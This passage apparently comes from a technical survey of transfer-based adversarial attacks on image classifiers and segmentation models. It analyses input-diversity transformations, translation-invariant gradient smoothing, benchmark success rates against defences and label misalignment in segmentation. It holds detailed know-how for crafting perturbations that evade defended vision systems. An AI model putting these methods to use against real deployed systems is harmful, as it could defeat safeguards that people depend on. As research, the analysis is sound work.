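$f \circ T$ does not resemble another model if its gradient points in almost the same direction as the gradient of $f$, or if the two gradients differ in ways unrelated to the differences between networks. Flipping is an example of the first case. Classifiers are usually trained on flipped images too, so a flip should change the loss very little, but it provides only one alternative view, while resizing and padding provide thousands.

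Liu and colleagues tried to measure the second possibility. They passed 21 transformed versions of each image through the early layers of a ResNet-18 and of a vision transformer (ViT), a network that divides the image into patches and relates them through attention. For each network, they measured how much the versions differed in their effect on those layers, then compared the two sets of distances. A small gap means the transformations vary the two networks' responses in similar ways. Their own attack had the smallest gap, 0.055, and the best transfer from ResNet-18 to ViT, 69.1%. But the measure doesn't order the other attacks reliably. SIA, which applies a different transformation to each block of the image, had a gap of 0.116 and fooled the ViT on 47.0% of images. DeCoWA, which warps the image elastically, had a larger gap, 0.193, but fooled it more often, on 53.7% of images.

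Optimising against more transformations improves transfer to other networks. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of copies per iteration from 10 to 101, their attack's success on PiT, another vision transformer, rose from 71.4% to 82.9%. This is consistent with the step from surrogate variants to unseen networks, which would fail if the gains were confined to new transformations of the surrogate. But averaging more copies also makes the gradient estimate less noisy, which could improve the attack even if the copies did not resemble other models at all.

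### Later transformations

Most later designs average over several copies at each iteration, as EOT does, but for a different purpose. They differ from one another mainly in how they transform each copy.

Lin and colleagues' scale-invariant method (SIM) divides the pixel values by successive powers of two, so "scale" refers to intensity and the copies get darker without changing size. Admix adds features of a competing class by mixing in a small proportion of an image from that class. The spectrum simulation method (SSM) adds noise, splits the image into spatial frequencies, rescales these at random and converts the result back to pixels. Block shuffle and rotation (BSR) cuts the image into blocks, then rearranges and rotates them.

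Zou and colleagues' diversity ensemble (DEM) averages the surrogate's raw class scores over five randomly resized copies of the image, with canvases from 340 to 500 pixels. They compared it with an attack that combined DI with five of SIM's darkened copies. Both attacks also used momentum and gradient smoothing. When transferred from Inception v3 to an adversarially trained version of the same network, DEM had a success rate of 70.1% and the other attack 48.4%. Both used five copies, so the choice of transformation clearly matters.

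FRO, an attack by Liu and colleagues, resizes different parts of the image by different amounts, whereas DI rescales the whole image at once. It cuts the image at two random points along each dimension, resizes the resulting strips while keeping the total size constant, and then tilts the whole image in perspective by up to 15 degrees.

### The 2026 benchmark

Papers that introduce attacks usually choose their own baselines and settings. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reran more than a hundred attacks under common conditions: 1,000 images, ten iterations, a budget of 16/255 (twice the usual one in segmentation) and, for the transformations, MI as the underlying update. The surrogate was a ResNet-50. Averaging their success rates over the undefended targets, three convolutional networks and four vision transformers, gives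 the following:

| Attack | Surrogate | Convolutional targets | Transformer targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI alone | 99.9% | 49.6% | 22.8% |
| MaskBlock | 100.0% | 55.3% | 28.3% |
| SIM | 100.0% | 62.2% | 38.3% |
| DI | 98.7% | 64.8% | 40.5% |
| Admix | 100.0% | 75.1% | 50.6% |
| SSM | 98.0% | 86.1% | 67.8% |
| DEM | 99.9% | 91.1% | 65.3% |
| BSR | 99.0% | 94.4% | 77.1% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.7% | 94.8% |

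(MaskBlock hides one block of the image at a time. OPS combines many transformations with random perturbations.)

DI still outperforms momentum alone, as it did in 2018, but newer methods perform far better than DI. Wang and colleagues also found that several attacks published after DEM perform worse than DEM, which they attribute to papers omitting strong baselines. MaskBlock, which resembles the region masking in SegTrans, adds little here.

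The benchmark also lets us compare transformed copies with real extra surrogates. When Wang and colleagues ran a basic ensemble attack on four convolutional networks, it fooled the transformers on 54.4% of images on average. DI on ResNet-50 alone did worse, as expected given that its copies share weights. DEM did better than the ensemble with a single network, using five copies per iteration in Zou's version compared with the ensemble's four networks. The four convolutional networks may be too alike to represent a transformer, or the copies may help in some way that has little to do with imitating other models.

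Wang and colleagues note that many recent attacks improve transfer by computing gradients on many copies of an image, and they ask authors to report the computation involved. However, they do not report running times or rank the attacks at an equal number of copies, so the ranking is less useful for comparing how much computation the attacks need. Ten iterations with 101 copies need 1,010 gradient computations per image, compared with 10 for DI.

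Liu and colleagues used the same number of copies for each method, with ResNet-18 as the surrogate, and the differences were smaller than in the benchmark. In the benchmark, OPS fools PiT on 95.3% of images and DeCoWA on 63.9%. In Liu's experiments, OPS had a success rate of 51.6% and DeCoWA 52.0% with 10 copies, rising to 77.1% and 70.0% with 101 copies. The surrogates differ, but much of OPS's lead in the benchmark probably comes from its computation budget. FRO beat both methods at 10 and 101 copies. However, Liu and colleagues chose its settings by average success on target models, which an attacker without access to those models could not do.

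Running time is a poor measure of how many copies an attack uses. At 101 copies, FRO took 1.85 seconds per image, while the slowest attack took 39.52 seconds. That attack was SID, which varies the scale and position of the image. Most of the gap probably comes from how the attacks are programmed, because FRO's code processes the copies in parallel and SID's processes them mostly one after another. The parallel version needs more memory, 5.7 GB compared with 1.9 GB.

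### Competing explanations

Image diversity alone does not explain the benefit, because stronger distortion would then keep improving transfer, and in Zou's results without smoothing it did not. Preserved semantics, meaning that the object stays recognisable after the transformation, explains why too much distortion hurts. It cannot explain the whole benefit, since flipping preserves the object perfectly and transferred less well than resizing. The layout of the whole image does not seem essential either. BSR scrambles it, yet averages 84.5% over the benchmark's seven undefended targets, slightly above the 81.8% of DeCoWA, which constrains its warping to keep the image's structure intact. Local parts survive BSR's shuffling, so a weaker version of the semantic explanation remains possible.

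BSR's own rationale is that shuffling blocks should stop the perturbation from concentrating on the regions that matter most to the surrogate, which are shown in attention heat maps like those in SegTrans. Here too, a change in attention alongside better transfer does not establish that one causes the other. A proper test would compare transformations that change the heat map by different amounts but vary the gradient equally.

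Xie and colleagues proposed a geometric hypothesis but did not test it. Networks trained on the same data may have similar decision boundaries. A perturbation that survives small transformations must be adversarial throughout a region and not just at one point, so a slightly different boundary is less likely to exclude it. In the benchmark, results from attacks that don't transform the image provide some support. MEF, the best of the benchmark's gradient-based methods, samples points near the current adversarial image and searches for an image around which the loss stays high. It averages 86.7% on the same seven targets, ahead of BSR. Adding a small offset to the image is formally a transformation too, so MEF can also be described as attacking many modified surrogates. The "new model" description is therefore very general, and it can't predict which transformations will work without a measure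 of which modifications resemble real networks.

Zou and colleagues have a more mechanical explanation. They observed that the gradient of a resized copy contains horizontal and vertical stripes of zeros, probably because shrinking the enlarged image skips some rows and columns. They argue that blurring destroys less information in a striped gradient than in an ordinary one, so DI protects the gradient from TI's smoothing. This could explain why large canvases help only when the attack also uses TI. It cannot be the main reason that DI works, because Xie and colleagues more than doubled transfer without smoothing.

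## Smoothing the gradient for translation invariance

Translation-invariant smoothing (TI) blurs the gradient before each update. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (Dong, Pang and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to fool ImageNet classifiers whose defences had withstood earlier transfer attacks. Heat maps suggested that normally trained networks rely on similar regions of an image, while defended networks rely on different ones. A perturbation optimised on a single image might therefore be tied to the regions the surrogate relies on. To avoid this, the paper optimises the perturbation for many slightly shifted copies of the image, much as DI does with resized copies. TI approximates the gradients of all these copies using a single gradient, so it never has to pass the copies through the surrogate.

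### From shifted images to one convolution

Let $T_{ij}$ shift an image by $i$ pixels along one axis and $j$ along the other, where both range from $-k$ to $k$. The attack maximises a weighted sum of losses:

$$\max_{x^{adv}} \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, J(T_{ij}(x^{adv}), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x^{adv} - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

The weights $w_{ij}$ add up to one. Larger shifts should get smaller weights, so that the perturbation still works on the unshifted image. A shift moves pixels without changing their values, so the chain rule only has to move the gradient back:

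$$\nabla_x J(T_{ij}(x), y) = T_{-i,-j}\Big(\nabla_z J(z, y)\big|_{z = T_{ij}(x)}\Big).$$

This is the transpose rule from DI, and the transpose of a shift is the opposite shift. So far the computation is exact, except for pixels lost at the border. But the attack needs one gradient for each of the $(2k+1)^2$ shifted images, or 225 per iteration for shifts of up to seven pixels.

Dong and colleagues avoid this cost by assuming that convolutional networks are nearly translation invariant over small distances. A slightly shifted image is then almost the same input, and they infer that its gradient is almost the same too:

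$$\nabla_z J(z, y)\big|_{z = T_{ij}(x)} \approx \nabla_x J(x, y).$$

With this substitution, the sum contains only shifted copies of a single gradient. A weighted sum of shifted copies is a convolution, so

$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, T_{-i,-j}(\nabla_x J(x, y)) = W * \nabla_x J(x, y),$$

where the kernel $W$ is a $(2k+1)$ by $(2k+1)$ grid of the weights. BIM with TI becomes

$$x^{adv}_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_\epsilon\{x^{adv}_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(W * \nabla_x J(x^{adv}_t, y))\}.$$

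With MI, the attack adds the smoothed gradient to the running sum, and with DI, it smooths the gradient computed on the resized copy. Either way, TI adds one convolution per iteration, which takes little compute.

The segmentation literature sometimes describes this step misleadingly. In their equations, He and colleagues convolve the loss gradient with a Gaussian kernel, which leaves the surrogate's internal features unchanged. Yet they write that a transferable attack needs "translation-invariant features", which sounds like a property of what the model has learned.

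### The kernels and what they do to the signs

Dong and colleagues tested three kernels, each scaled so that its entries add up to one:

- uniform, with $W_{ij} = 1/(2k+1)^2$;
- linear, with $W_{ij} \propto \left(1 - \frac{|i|}{k+1}\right)\left(1 - \frac{|j|}{k+1}\right)$;
- Gaussian, with $W_{ij} \propto \exp\left(-\frac{i^2 + j^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$ and $\sigma = k/\sqrt{3}$.

A one-dimensional example shows the effect. Take six pixels in a row with the gradient (0, 4, −1, −1, 4, 0). For $k = 1$ the linear kernel is (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), so each smoothed value is half the pixel's own gradient plus a quarter of each neighbour's. At the third pixel this gives 4/4 − 1/2 − 1/4 = 0.25. Treating everything beyond the ends as zero, the smoothed gradient is

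$$(1,\; 1.75,\; 0.25,\; 0.25,\; 1.75,\; 1).$$

Without smoothing, BIM raises the second and fifth pixels, lowers the middle two and leaves the first and last unchanged. With smoothing, it raises all six, so the middle two move against their own gradients because their neighbours' gradients are larger.

Smoothing makes the step less effective on the surrogate. A step of size $\alpha$ raises the surrogate's loss by about $\alpha$ times the sum of each gradient entry multiplied by the sign of its pixel's change. That sum is 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10 without smoothing and 4 − 1 − 1 + 4 = 6 with it. To first order, no step within the same limit raises this loss more than a step along the sign of the true gradient, so any benefit from smoothing must come on the target.

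Anyone reimplementing the Gaussian kernel should check its width, because Dong and colleagues state that $\sigma = k/\sqrt{3}$ makes the kernel's radius $3\sigma$, when it makes the radius about $1.7\sigma$. For a 15 by 15 kernel, where $k = 7$, their formula gives $\sigma \approx 4.0$, whereas a radius of $3\sigma$ would require $\sigma \approx 2.3$. A striped pattern in the gradient that repeats every eight pixels keeps about 3% of its strength with the larger $\sigma$ and 19% with the smaller one.

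### A check on the derivation

To check the step from near-invariance of the loss to an unchanged gradient, we derive what would happen if the invariance were perfect. This derivation does not appear in the paper on TI.

Let $S$ be a circular shift, in which pixels that leave one edge of the image re-enter at the opposite edge. Suppose that $J(Sx, y) = J(x, y)$ for every image and every such shift. Differentiating both sides gives

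$$S^{-1}\,\nabla_z J(z, y)\big|_{z = Sx} = \nabla_x J(x, y), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \nabla_z J(z, y)\big|_{z = Sx} = S\,\nabla_x J(x, y).$$

The gradient of an invariant loss therefore moves with the image, which makes it equivariant. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (2023) proves this more generally, for any differentiable function that is invariant under transformations of this kind.

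Now put this into the weighted sum. Each term takes the gradient at a shifted image, which is the original gradient shifted, and shifts it back:

$$\sum_S w_S\, S^{-1}\big(S\,\nabla_x J(x, y)\big) = \sum_S w_S\,\nabla_x J(x, y) = \nabla_x J(x, y).$$

If shifting the image never changes the loss, the weighted average of the losses over the shifted images equals the original loss, so its gradient is the original gradient, with no smoothing.

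In the six-pixel example, moving the image one pixel to the right moves the gradient to (0, 0, 4, −1, −1, 4). Shifting this gradient back restores (0, 4, −1, −1, 4, 0), so averaging over shifts leaves the two negative values in place. TI instead uses (0, 4, −1, −1, 4, 0) as the gradient of the moved image too. It then shifts this gradient one pixel to the left, to (4, −1, −1, 4, 0, 0), and averages the misaligned copies.

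The convolution requires the gradient to stay the same when the image shifts, but under perfect invariance the gradient shifts with the image. Both conditions can hold only if the gradient equals its shifted copies. It must then have the same value at every pixel, so blurring it changes nothing.

Dong and colleagues' experiment does not show that the gradient at each pixel stays nearly the same when the image shifts. They shifted 1,000 images by up to ten pixels in each direction, averaged the loss over the images at each shift, and found that it varied smoothly for four networks. But a perfectly invariant network would have the same loss at every shift, even though its gradient would move by the full shift each time. The gradient at a given pixel can therefore change a lot even when the loss barely changes.

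Real networks are not perfectly invariant, so the result does not carry over to them exactly. *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2021) calls it a mistake to assume that convolutional networks are invariant to translation or that modern ones are equivariant. Convolution and pooling are equivariant, apart from edge effects, when they operate at every position, but layers that skip positions sample different pixels after a one-pixel shift. Part of the gradient may then move with the image while another part stays tied to the network's sampling grid. True averaging over shifts would preserve the first part and blur the second, whereas TI blurs both.

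The same convolution does follow from a different objective, in which the image stays fixed and only the perturbation $\delta$ slides across it:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, J(x + T_{ij}(\delta), y).$$

At the start of the attack $\delta$ is zero, so every term uses the gradient at the same clean image, and the gradient of the sum is exactly $W * \nabla_x J(x, y)$. FGSM with TI is therefore an exact one-step attack on this objective. This too is our own observation. In later iterations the equality becomes an approximation that worsens as the perturbation grows. On this reading, TI optimizes for perturbations that need not line up precisely with the image's content. That is a reasonable goal for a transfer attack, but it is unrelated to the network being translation invariant.

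*Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) builds an attack, LI-Boost, on this idea. LI-Boost keeps the clean image in place, shifts only the perturbation and averages explicitly computed gradients, 30 per iteration in one setting. Adding it to TI improves transfer considerably without weakening the attack on the surrogate, so TI's convolution does not capture everything that real shifts provide. Some of the gain could come from the extra computation. The paper also tests MI with 300 iterations to match the total number of gradients, but long runs tend to overfit, which makes this baseline easier to beat.

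One could test Dong and colleagues' derivation directly by computing the gradients of the shifted images and comparing the resulting attack's transferability with that of the convolution-based attack. They mention sampling a few shifts as a feasible alternative, but their experiments compare only smoothed and unsmoothed attacks.

### Results against defences in 2019

The experiments used 1,000 images from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks, a budget of 16/255 and ten iterations. The targets were eight defences. Three were adversarially trained networks, whose training includes perturbed images. The others processed the image before classifying it, for instance with a denoising network (HGD), random resizing and padding, or JPEG compression. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the success rates averaged over all eight were:

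| Attack | No smoothing | Uniform kernel | Linear kernel | Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 11.8% | 23.5% | 27.5% | 24.8% |
| MI | 14.5% | 26.8% | 29.9% | 29.5% |
| DI | 19.7% | 29.8% | 40.0% | 41.1% |

Every kernel improved every attack's success rate. Adding the Gaussian kernel to DI raised its success rate from 24.2% to 46.9% on one adversarially trained Inception v3 and from 9.7% to 38.3% on HGD. Smoothing improved DI more than MI, which would fit Zou and colleagues' idea that DI's striped gradients survive blurring better.

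Dong and colleagues then varied the length of the Gaussian kernel from 1, which means no smoothing, to 21. Success against five of the defences rose at first and levelled off beyond a length of 15, which they adopted. A kernel of that length corresponds to shifts of at most seven pixels in an image 299 pixels wide. This is hard to reconcile with the original motive, because the regions in attention heat maps are usually much larger than seven pixels, so such a small shift hardly moves the image from one region to another.

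The strongest attack combined DI and TI on four surrogates at once: Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and ResNet-152 v2. None of the surrogates had been trained to resist attacks. The attack fooled the eight defences on 82% of images on average, compared with 62% for DI without smoothing.

Smoothing helped less when Dong and colleagues limited the perturbation's overall energy (its L2 norm) instead of the change at each pixel. With the same four surrogates, it raised the average for DI from 49.9% to 62.4%, but the average for FGSM rose only from 20.9% to 21.8%, compared with 21.4% to 36.0% under the per-pixel limit. The two limits are not equivalent, so the comparison is loose, but it hints that the sign function plays a role. Taking signs gives a pixel with a tiny, unreliable gradient the same size step as a pixel with a large one. With smoothing, larger gradients nearby determine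 the direction of that step, as they did for the middle pixels in the example. An L2 attack normally steps along the gradient itself, so tiny entries do little harm even without smoothing.

### The kernel as a low-pass filter

A competing explanation of TI treats the kernel as a low-pass filter and does not rely on shifts. Smoothing weakens patterns that vary quickly from pixel to pixel and preserves those that vary slowly. For instance, the kernel (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) multiplies a wave of frequency $\theta$, in radians per pixel, by $(1 + \cos\theta)/2$. A constant gradient passes unchanged, a wave that repeats every four pixels loses half its amplitude, and a pattern that alternates between plus and minus at every pixel is removed. If fine patterns mostly reflect the surrogate's peculiarities, removing them should leave gradient directions that other networks share.

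TI filters the gradient rather than the finished perturbation. The sign function then turns every entry into a full step up or down, which produces broad patches with sharp edges. The perturbation is smoother than it would be without the filter, but it still contains some high frequencies.

Gradient smoothing won a competition before the translation argument appeared. For the targeted track, where the attack must produce a chosen wrong class, Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018), in *CAAD 2018*, filtered the gradient with a Gaussian simply to regularise it. They attacked an ensemble of Inception v3 and four adversarially trained networks with a budget of 32 grey levels. After ten iterations, MI produced the chosen class for 0.12% of images on NASNet, a normally trained network outside the ensemble. Adding smoothing raised this to 29.6%, and adding both smoothing and random resizing and padding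 raised it to 45.9%. Random resizing and padding without smoothing reached 0.86% after ten iterations and 42.5% after about a hundred. The entrants called the effectiveness of smoothing "not well-understood".

A few months later, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) ran the most careful test of the low-pass account in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*. They tested whether low frequencies matter in themselves or whether any restriction on the perturbation would help. They used the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which writes an image as a sum of waves of different frequencies, to confine MI's perturbation to low frequencies or to the same number of medium, high or randomly selected ones. In a typical setting, each subset contained 18.3% of the components.

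Low-frequency perturbations outperformed those restricted to the other frequency subsets in every setting. They also transferred far better than unrestricted perturbations did against adversarially trained networks and the four best defences from the 2017 competition. The winning defence put a denoiser in front of an adversarially trained network, but the denoiser added no protection. Blurring the perturbation with a 7 by 7 Gaussian produced the same trends. This supports the view that TI works against defences because it is a low-pass filter.

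These experiments do not support the idea that high frequencies are generally specific to the surrogate, because removing them did not help attacks transfer between normally trained networks. Sharma and colleagues attribute the benefit to the target networks. Adversarial training reduced vulnerability to high-frequency perturbations but left much of the vulnerability to low-frequency ones, whereas undefended networks share weaknesses at higher frequencies too. The benefit of removing high frequencies also depended on image size. On CIFAR-10, which has 32-by-32-pixel images, restricting an attack between two adversarially trained networks to ever lower frequencies cut its success rate from 38.1% to 20.0%.

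In the 2019 results, the effect of TI on normally trained targets varied with the target network. Dong and colleagues chose a smaller 7 by 7 kernel for these targets, reasoning that such networks already rely on similar regions. When both surrogate and target came from the four networks listed above, adding TI to DI made no difference on average, with changes across the twelve pairs ranging from a loss of 3.9 points to a gain of 2.8. On VGG-16 and the original ResNet-152, which are also normally trained, TI raised attack success by 8.4 to 11.9 points from every surrogate.

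Input size may be the reason, since VGG-16 and the original ResNet usually take images 224 pixels wide instead of 299, and shrinking an image blurs fine patterns before the network processes them. Architecture is an unlikely reason, because the original ResNet-152 and its second version are similar. If input size is the reason, smoothing helps whenever something between the attack and the prediction removes fine detail, even if it wasn't intended as a defence.

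The low-pass account could also explain why the uniform kernel performs poorly. A uniform kernel 15 pixels long reverses the sign of some patterns in the gradient instead of removing them. For example, a pattern that repeats every ten pixels is inverted and reduced to about 22% of its strength, so it pushes pixels in the wrong direction. The linear kernel never inverts a pattern, and the Gaussian does so only slightly.

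JPEG compression fits this explanation less well. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the Gaussian kernel helped least against JPEG, whichever attack it was combined with, even though JPEG mainly discards fine detail and smoothing should therefore help a great deal. For DI, the gain was 6.3 points against JPEG, compared with 19.8 to 28.6 against the other seven defences.

Too much smoothing can weaken an attack. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) trained a network to generate perturbations and then blurred them. Against adversarially trained targets, a kernel of size 3 worked best, and larger ones weakened the attack. TI may tolerate much larger kernels because it blurs the gradient before taking the sign, which keeps every step at full size, whereas blurring a finished perturbation shrinks it.

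Smoothing can make a perturbation more noticeable without changing its $\epsilon$. Sharma and colleagues found that low-frequency perturbations are visible at 16/255. An evaluator who compares TI with an unsmoothed attack at the same $\epsilon$ should therefore look at the images as well as the success rates.

Recent attacks often favor low frequencies without appealing to translation invariance. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), which targets language models that accept images, applies the DCT to the gradient, multiplies each component by $(1-d)^p$, and converts the result back. Here $d$ runs from 0 at the lowest frequency to 1 at the highest. This is meant to remove noise specific to the surrogate. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization* (2025) also strengthens low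 and medium frequencies, on the grounds that models have them in common. *Season* (2026) instead separates the high-frequency part of the gradient and uses it to attack background textures.

### TI in the 2026 benchmark

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues shows how uneven TI's benefit is:

| Target | MI | MI with TI | MI with DI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three convolutional networks, average | 49.6% | 47.9% | 64.8% |
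| Four vision transformers, average | 22.8% | 18.5% | 40.5% |
| Adversarially trained network | 40.6% | 41.7% | 41.4% |
| HGD | 17.9% | 25.4% | 42.0% |
| Randomised smoothing | 27.4% | 32.5% | 28.8% |
| NRP | 58.5% | 56.6% | 58.3% |
| DiffPure | 13.3% | 32.3% | 19.9% |

(Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes a vote. NRP removes perturbations with a trained network, and DiffPure with a diffusion model, which adds noise and then reconstructs the image.)

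TI does slightly worse than momentum alone on undefended networks and clearly worse on transformers. It beats DI by a wide margin only on DiffPure, where added noise should obscure fine patterns before coarse ones. PI-FGSM, another attack in the benchmark, uses a kernel to spread the part of a step that exceeds the budget to neighbouring pixels. It also does worse than MI on the Swin transformer (20.6% compared with 28.1%) but relatively well on DiffPure (38.3%). Newer transformations have overtaken TI even on DiffPure, which OPS fools on 88.9% of images.

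The benchmark tests each technique separately, but TI achieved its best results in 2019 when combined with DI. Its low ranking is therefore weak evidence about what smoothing adds to a stronger attack.

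## What changes when every pixel has a label

DI and TI come from work on image classifiers, where slightly resizing or shifting the image leaves the correct answer unchanged. In segmentation, the correct answer is a label map, which must be resized or shifted with the image. This difference affects how an attack should use the two techniques and why we should expect them to work.

### Invariance and equivariance

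Let $T$ be a transformation such as a shift or a resize, and $F$ a network. $F$ is invariant to $T$ if

$$F(Tx) = F(x),$$

and equivariant if

$$F(Tx) = T\,F(x),$$

so that transforming the input transforms the output in the same way. Rahman, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees*, treat invariance as the special case of equivariance in which the output's transformation does nothing.

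An image one pixel high and five pixels wide might show a cat on grass, with the labels (grass, cat, cat, grass, grass). Shifting it one pixel to the right gives (grass, grass, cat, cat, grass). A good classifier outputs "cat" for both images, but a good segmentation model outputs the first list for the original image and the second list for the shifted one. Scoring the second output against the original labels counts pixels 2 and 4 as errors, even though the model labeled them correctly.

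Gu and colleagues argued in 2021 that transformation methods for classifiers assume the model predicts the same class when the image changes slightly, and that this assumption fails for segmentation models. More precisely, a cat's pixels still show a cat after the change, but at different coordinates.

He and colleagues nevertheless give the classifier's formula for DI in segmentation. Their equations for DI, both alone and combined with NI and TI, transform the image but leave the label map fixed. It is unclear whether their released code does the same. DI's original form would fail with a fixed label map because its canvas is larger than the image, so the model's prediction would be larger than the map and the loss could not compare them. A variant that shrinks the image and pads it back to its original size would run without any warning, even though the labels would no longer line up with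 the image's contents.

### How far the labels miss

Suppose such a variant shrinks a 513-pixel-wide image to 90%, or 462 pixels, and places it at the left edge of a 513-pixel canvas. Content at column 500 moves to column 450, but its label stays at column 500. The displacement is a tenth of the column number, so it grows from zero at the left edge to about 51 pixels at the right. Centring the image keeps its middle column aligned but still shifts its left and right edges by about 26 pixels each, in opposite directions.

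Now suppose a dog occupies columns 400 to 499 of the original. Ignoring vertical displacement, a row of pixels through the dog looks like this after the resize:

| Columns | Content | Fixed label |
|---|---|---|
| 360–399 | dog | background |
| 400–449 | dog | dog |
| 450–461 | background | dog |
| 462–499 | padding | dog |

The dog is now 90 columns wide, and 40 of those columns have the wrong label. The mismatch is worse for thin objects. In a Cityscapes image, which is 2048 pixels wide, the same resize moves content by up to 205 pixels, many times the width of a pole. Poles are a separate class in Cityscapes and count as much as road in mIoU.

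Backpropagation does not fix this mistake. The transpose rule given for DI carries each gradient entry back to the original pixels that produced it, so the gradient lines up with the image. The mistake is easy to overlook because the gradient is computed correctly, but for the wrong objective.

### What a wrong label does to the attack

A segmentation model converts its raw scores $z_c$ at each pixel into probabilities $p_c$ with the softmax function. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to a score is then

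$$\frac{\partial\, CE}{\partial z_c} = p_c - y_c,$$

where $y_c$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class. An attack that raises the loss pushes up the scores with a positive derivative and pushes down the others. For a pixel that shows a dog, with three possible classes, some cases are:

| Current prediction | Label in the loss | $p$ (dog, background, sofa) | Derivative (dog, background, sofa) |
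|---|---|---|---|
| dog | dog (correct) | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | −0.02, +0.01, +0.01 |
| dog | background (stale) | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | +0.98, −0.99, +0.01 |
| sofa | dog (correct) | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | −0.99, +0.01, +0.98 |
| sofa | background (stale) | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | +0.01, −0.99, +0.98 |

In the second row, raising the loss raises the score for dog, so the attack strengthens a prediction it is supposed to destroy. This push is about 50 times as strong as the one on the correctly labelled pixel in the first row, with absolute values summing to 1.98 and 0.04 respectively. If 5% of an image's pixels were like the one in the second row and the rest like the one in the first, that 5% would contribute 72% of the total.

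This derivation probably overstates the harm. It compares derivatives with respect to the scores, while the attack uses derivatives with respect to the image, which also depend on how strongly each pixel value affects each score. Wrong labels fall mostly near object boundaries, where models tend to be less confident than 98%. The reinforcement also stops once the surrogate no longer predicts dog. In the fourth row, the stale label does no harm because the attack pushes the pixel further towards sofa.

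The experiments of He and colleagues are consistent with misaligned labels having at most a mild effect. DI lowered the target's mIoU more than PGD did in all twelve of their transfers between different models, and it left the surrogate's mIoU within about one point of PGD's. Either their code moves the labels with the image, or DI tolerates substantial misalignment. Some tolerance is plausible because pixels well inside large objects keep the right label under small displacements, and DI skips the transformation in some iterations.

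In *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks*, Liang and Pun (2026) report that transformation-based attacks often perform poorly, or fail altogether, on segmentation and object detection. They attribute this to labels that do not move with the input. Their distinction between spatial and non-spatial transformations also helps sort the methods designed for classifiers. SIM is non-spatial because it only darkens copies of the image, so the original label map remains valid. DI, elastic warping and block shuffling are spatial because they move content. Shuffling moves it furthest, since a block can land on the other side of the image, under the labels of whatever was there before. BSR, which shuffles blocks, was among the stronger attacks in the 2026 benchmark on classifiers, so using a strong classification attack unchanged on segmentation could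 introduce the largest label errors.

### Keeping image and labels aligned

The obvious remedy is to apply the same transformation to the label map:

$$L(f(Tx),\, TY).$$

The label map should undergo the same spatial transformation as the image. Joint rescaling does this, and so does the spatial alignment algorithm of Liang and Pun, which extends the idea to other spatial transformations. The label map usually needs a different interpolation method, though, because resizing an image blends neighbouring pixel values, and blending class numbers is meaningless. PASCAL VOC numbers cat as 8, cow as 10 and dog as 12, so averaging the labels of a cat pixel and a dog pixel would give the label for cow. Nearest-neighbour interpolation avoids this by copying the closest label. One can also store the map as one layer of zeros and ones per class and blend each layer separately, which gives fractional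 labels along boundaries.

Padding needs separate treatment because it has no correct class. A square image shrunk to 90% in each dimension leaves 19% of the canvas empty. If the code labels this area as background, the attack is partly optimized to make the surrogate misclassify a black border that is absent from the finished adversarial image. The loss should exclude these pixels. Rahman and colleagues similarly exclude pixels that a rotation has moved out of bounds when they measure equivariance. The first remedy is still needed, because excluding the padding does not align the rest of the map.

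Alternatively, the attack can leave the labels alone and map the prediction back to the original frame:

$$L(T^{-1} f(Tx),\, Y).$$

Resizing the prediction back to the original resolution works with raw scores or probabilities, which can be interpolated without creating a false class, and gradients can be backpropagated through the resizing. Resizing the prediction also keeps small objects in the loss. Nearest-neighbour interpolation removes a one-pixel-wide pole from a half-size label map about half the time, whereas all the pole's pixels still count when the prediction is resized to full size. The drawback is that one low-resolution score then represents several original pixels. If a transformation discards part of the image, as a crop does, the loss must also exclude the labels of the missing part.

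The two losses agree when the network is exactly equivariant and the transformation is reversible. For real networks and moderate resizes, they should differ mainly along boundaries and on small objects. This expectation comes from the formulas, and one could test it by running the same attack with each loss and comparing transfer for each class.

An attack on features, such as FSPGD by Park and colleagues, needs no label map. Adding DI to it would create a similar alignment problem, because the clean reference image would have to go through the same resize.

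### Shifts with a label map

A shift allows a cleaner analysis than a resize because it involves no interpolation. As in the check on TI, let $S$ be a circular shift and let the weights $w_S$ add up to one. Suppose the segmentation model is exactly equivariant, so $f(Sx) = S f(x)$. The loss averages over pixels, so moving the prediction and the label map together does not change it. If the labels move with the image, then

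$$\sum_S w_S\, L(f(Sx), SY) = \sum_S w_S\, L(S f(x), SY) = L(f(x), Y).$$

The shifted copies add no information, because their average loss and its gradient are the same as those of the original image, just as they would be for a perfectly invariant classifier.

If the labels stay fixed,

$$\sum_S w_S\, L(f(Sx), Y) = \sum_S w_S\, L(f(x), S^{-1}Y) = L(f(x), \bar{Y}), \qquad \bar{Y} = \sum_S w_S\, S^{-1}Y.$$

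The last step works because cross-entropy is linear in the label. Attacking shifted images with a fixed label map is therefore the same as attacking the original image with a blurred label map.

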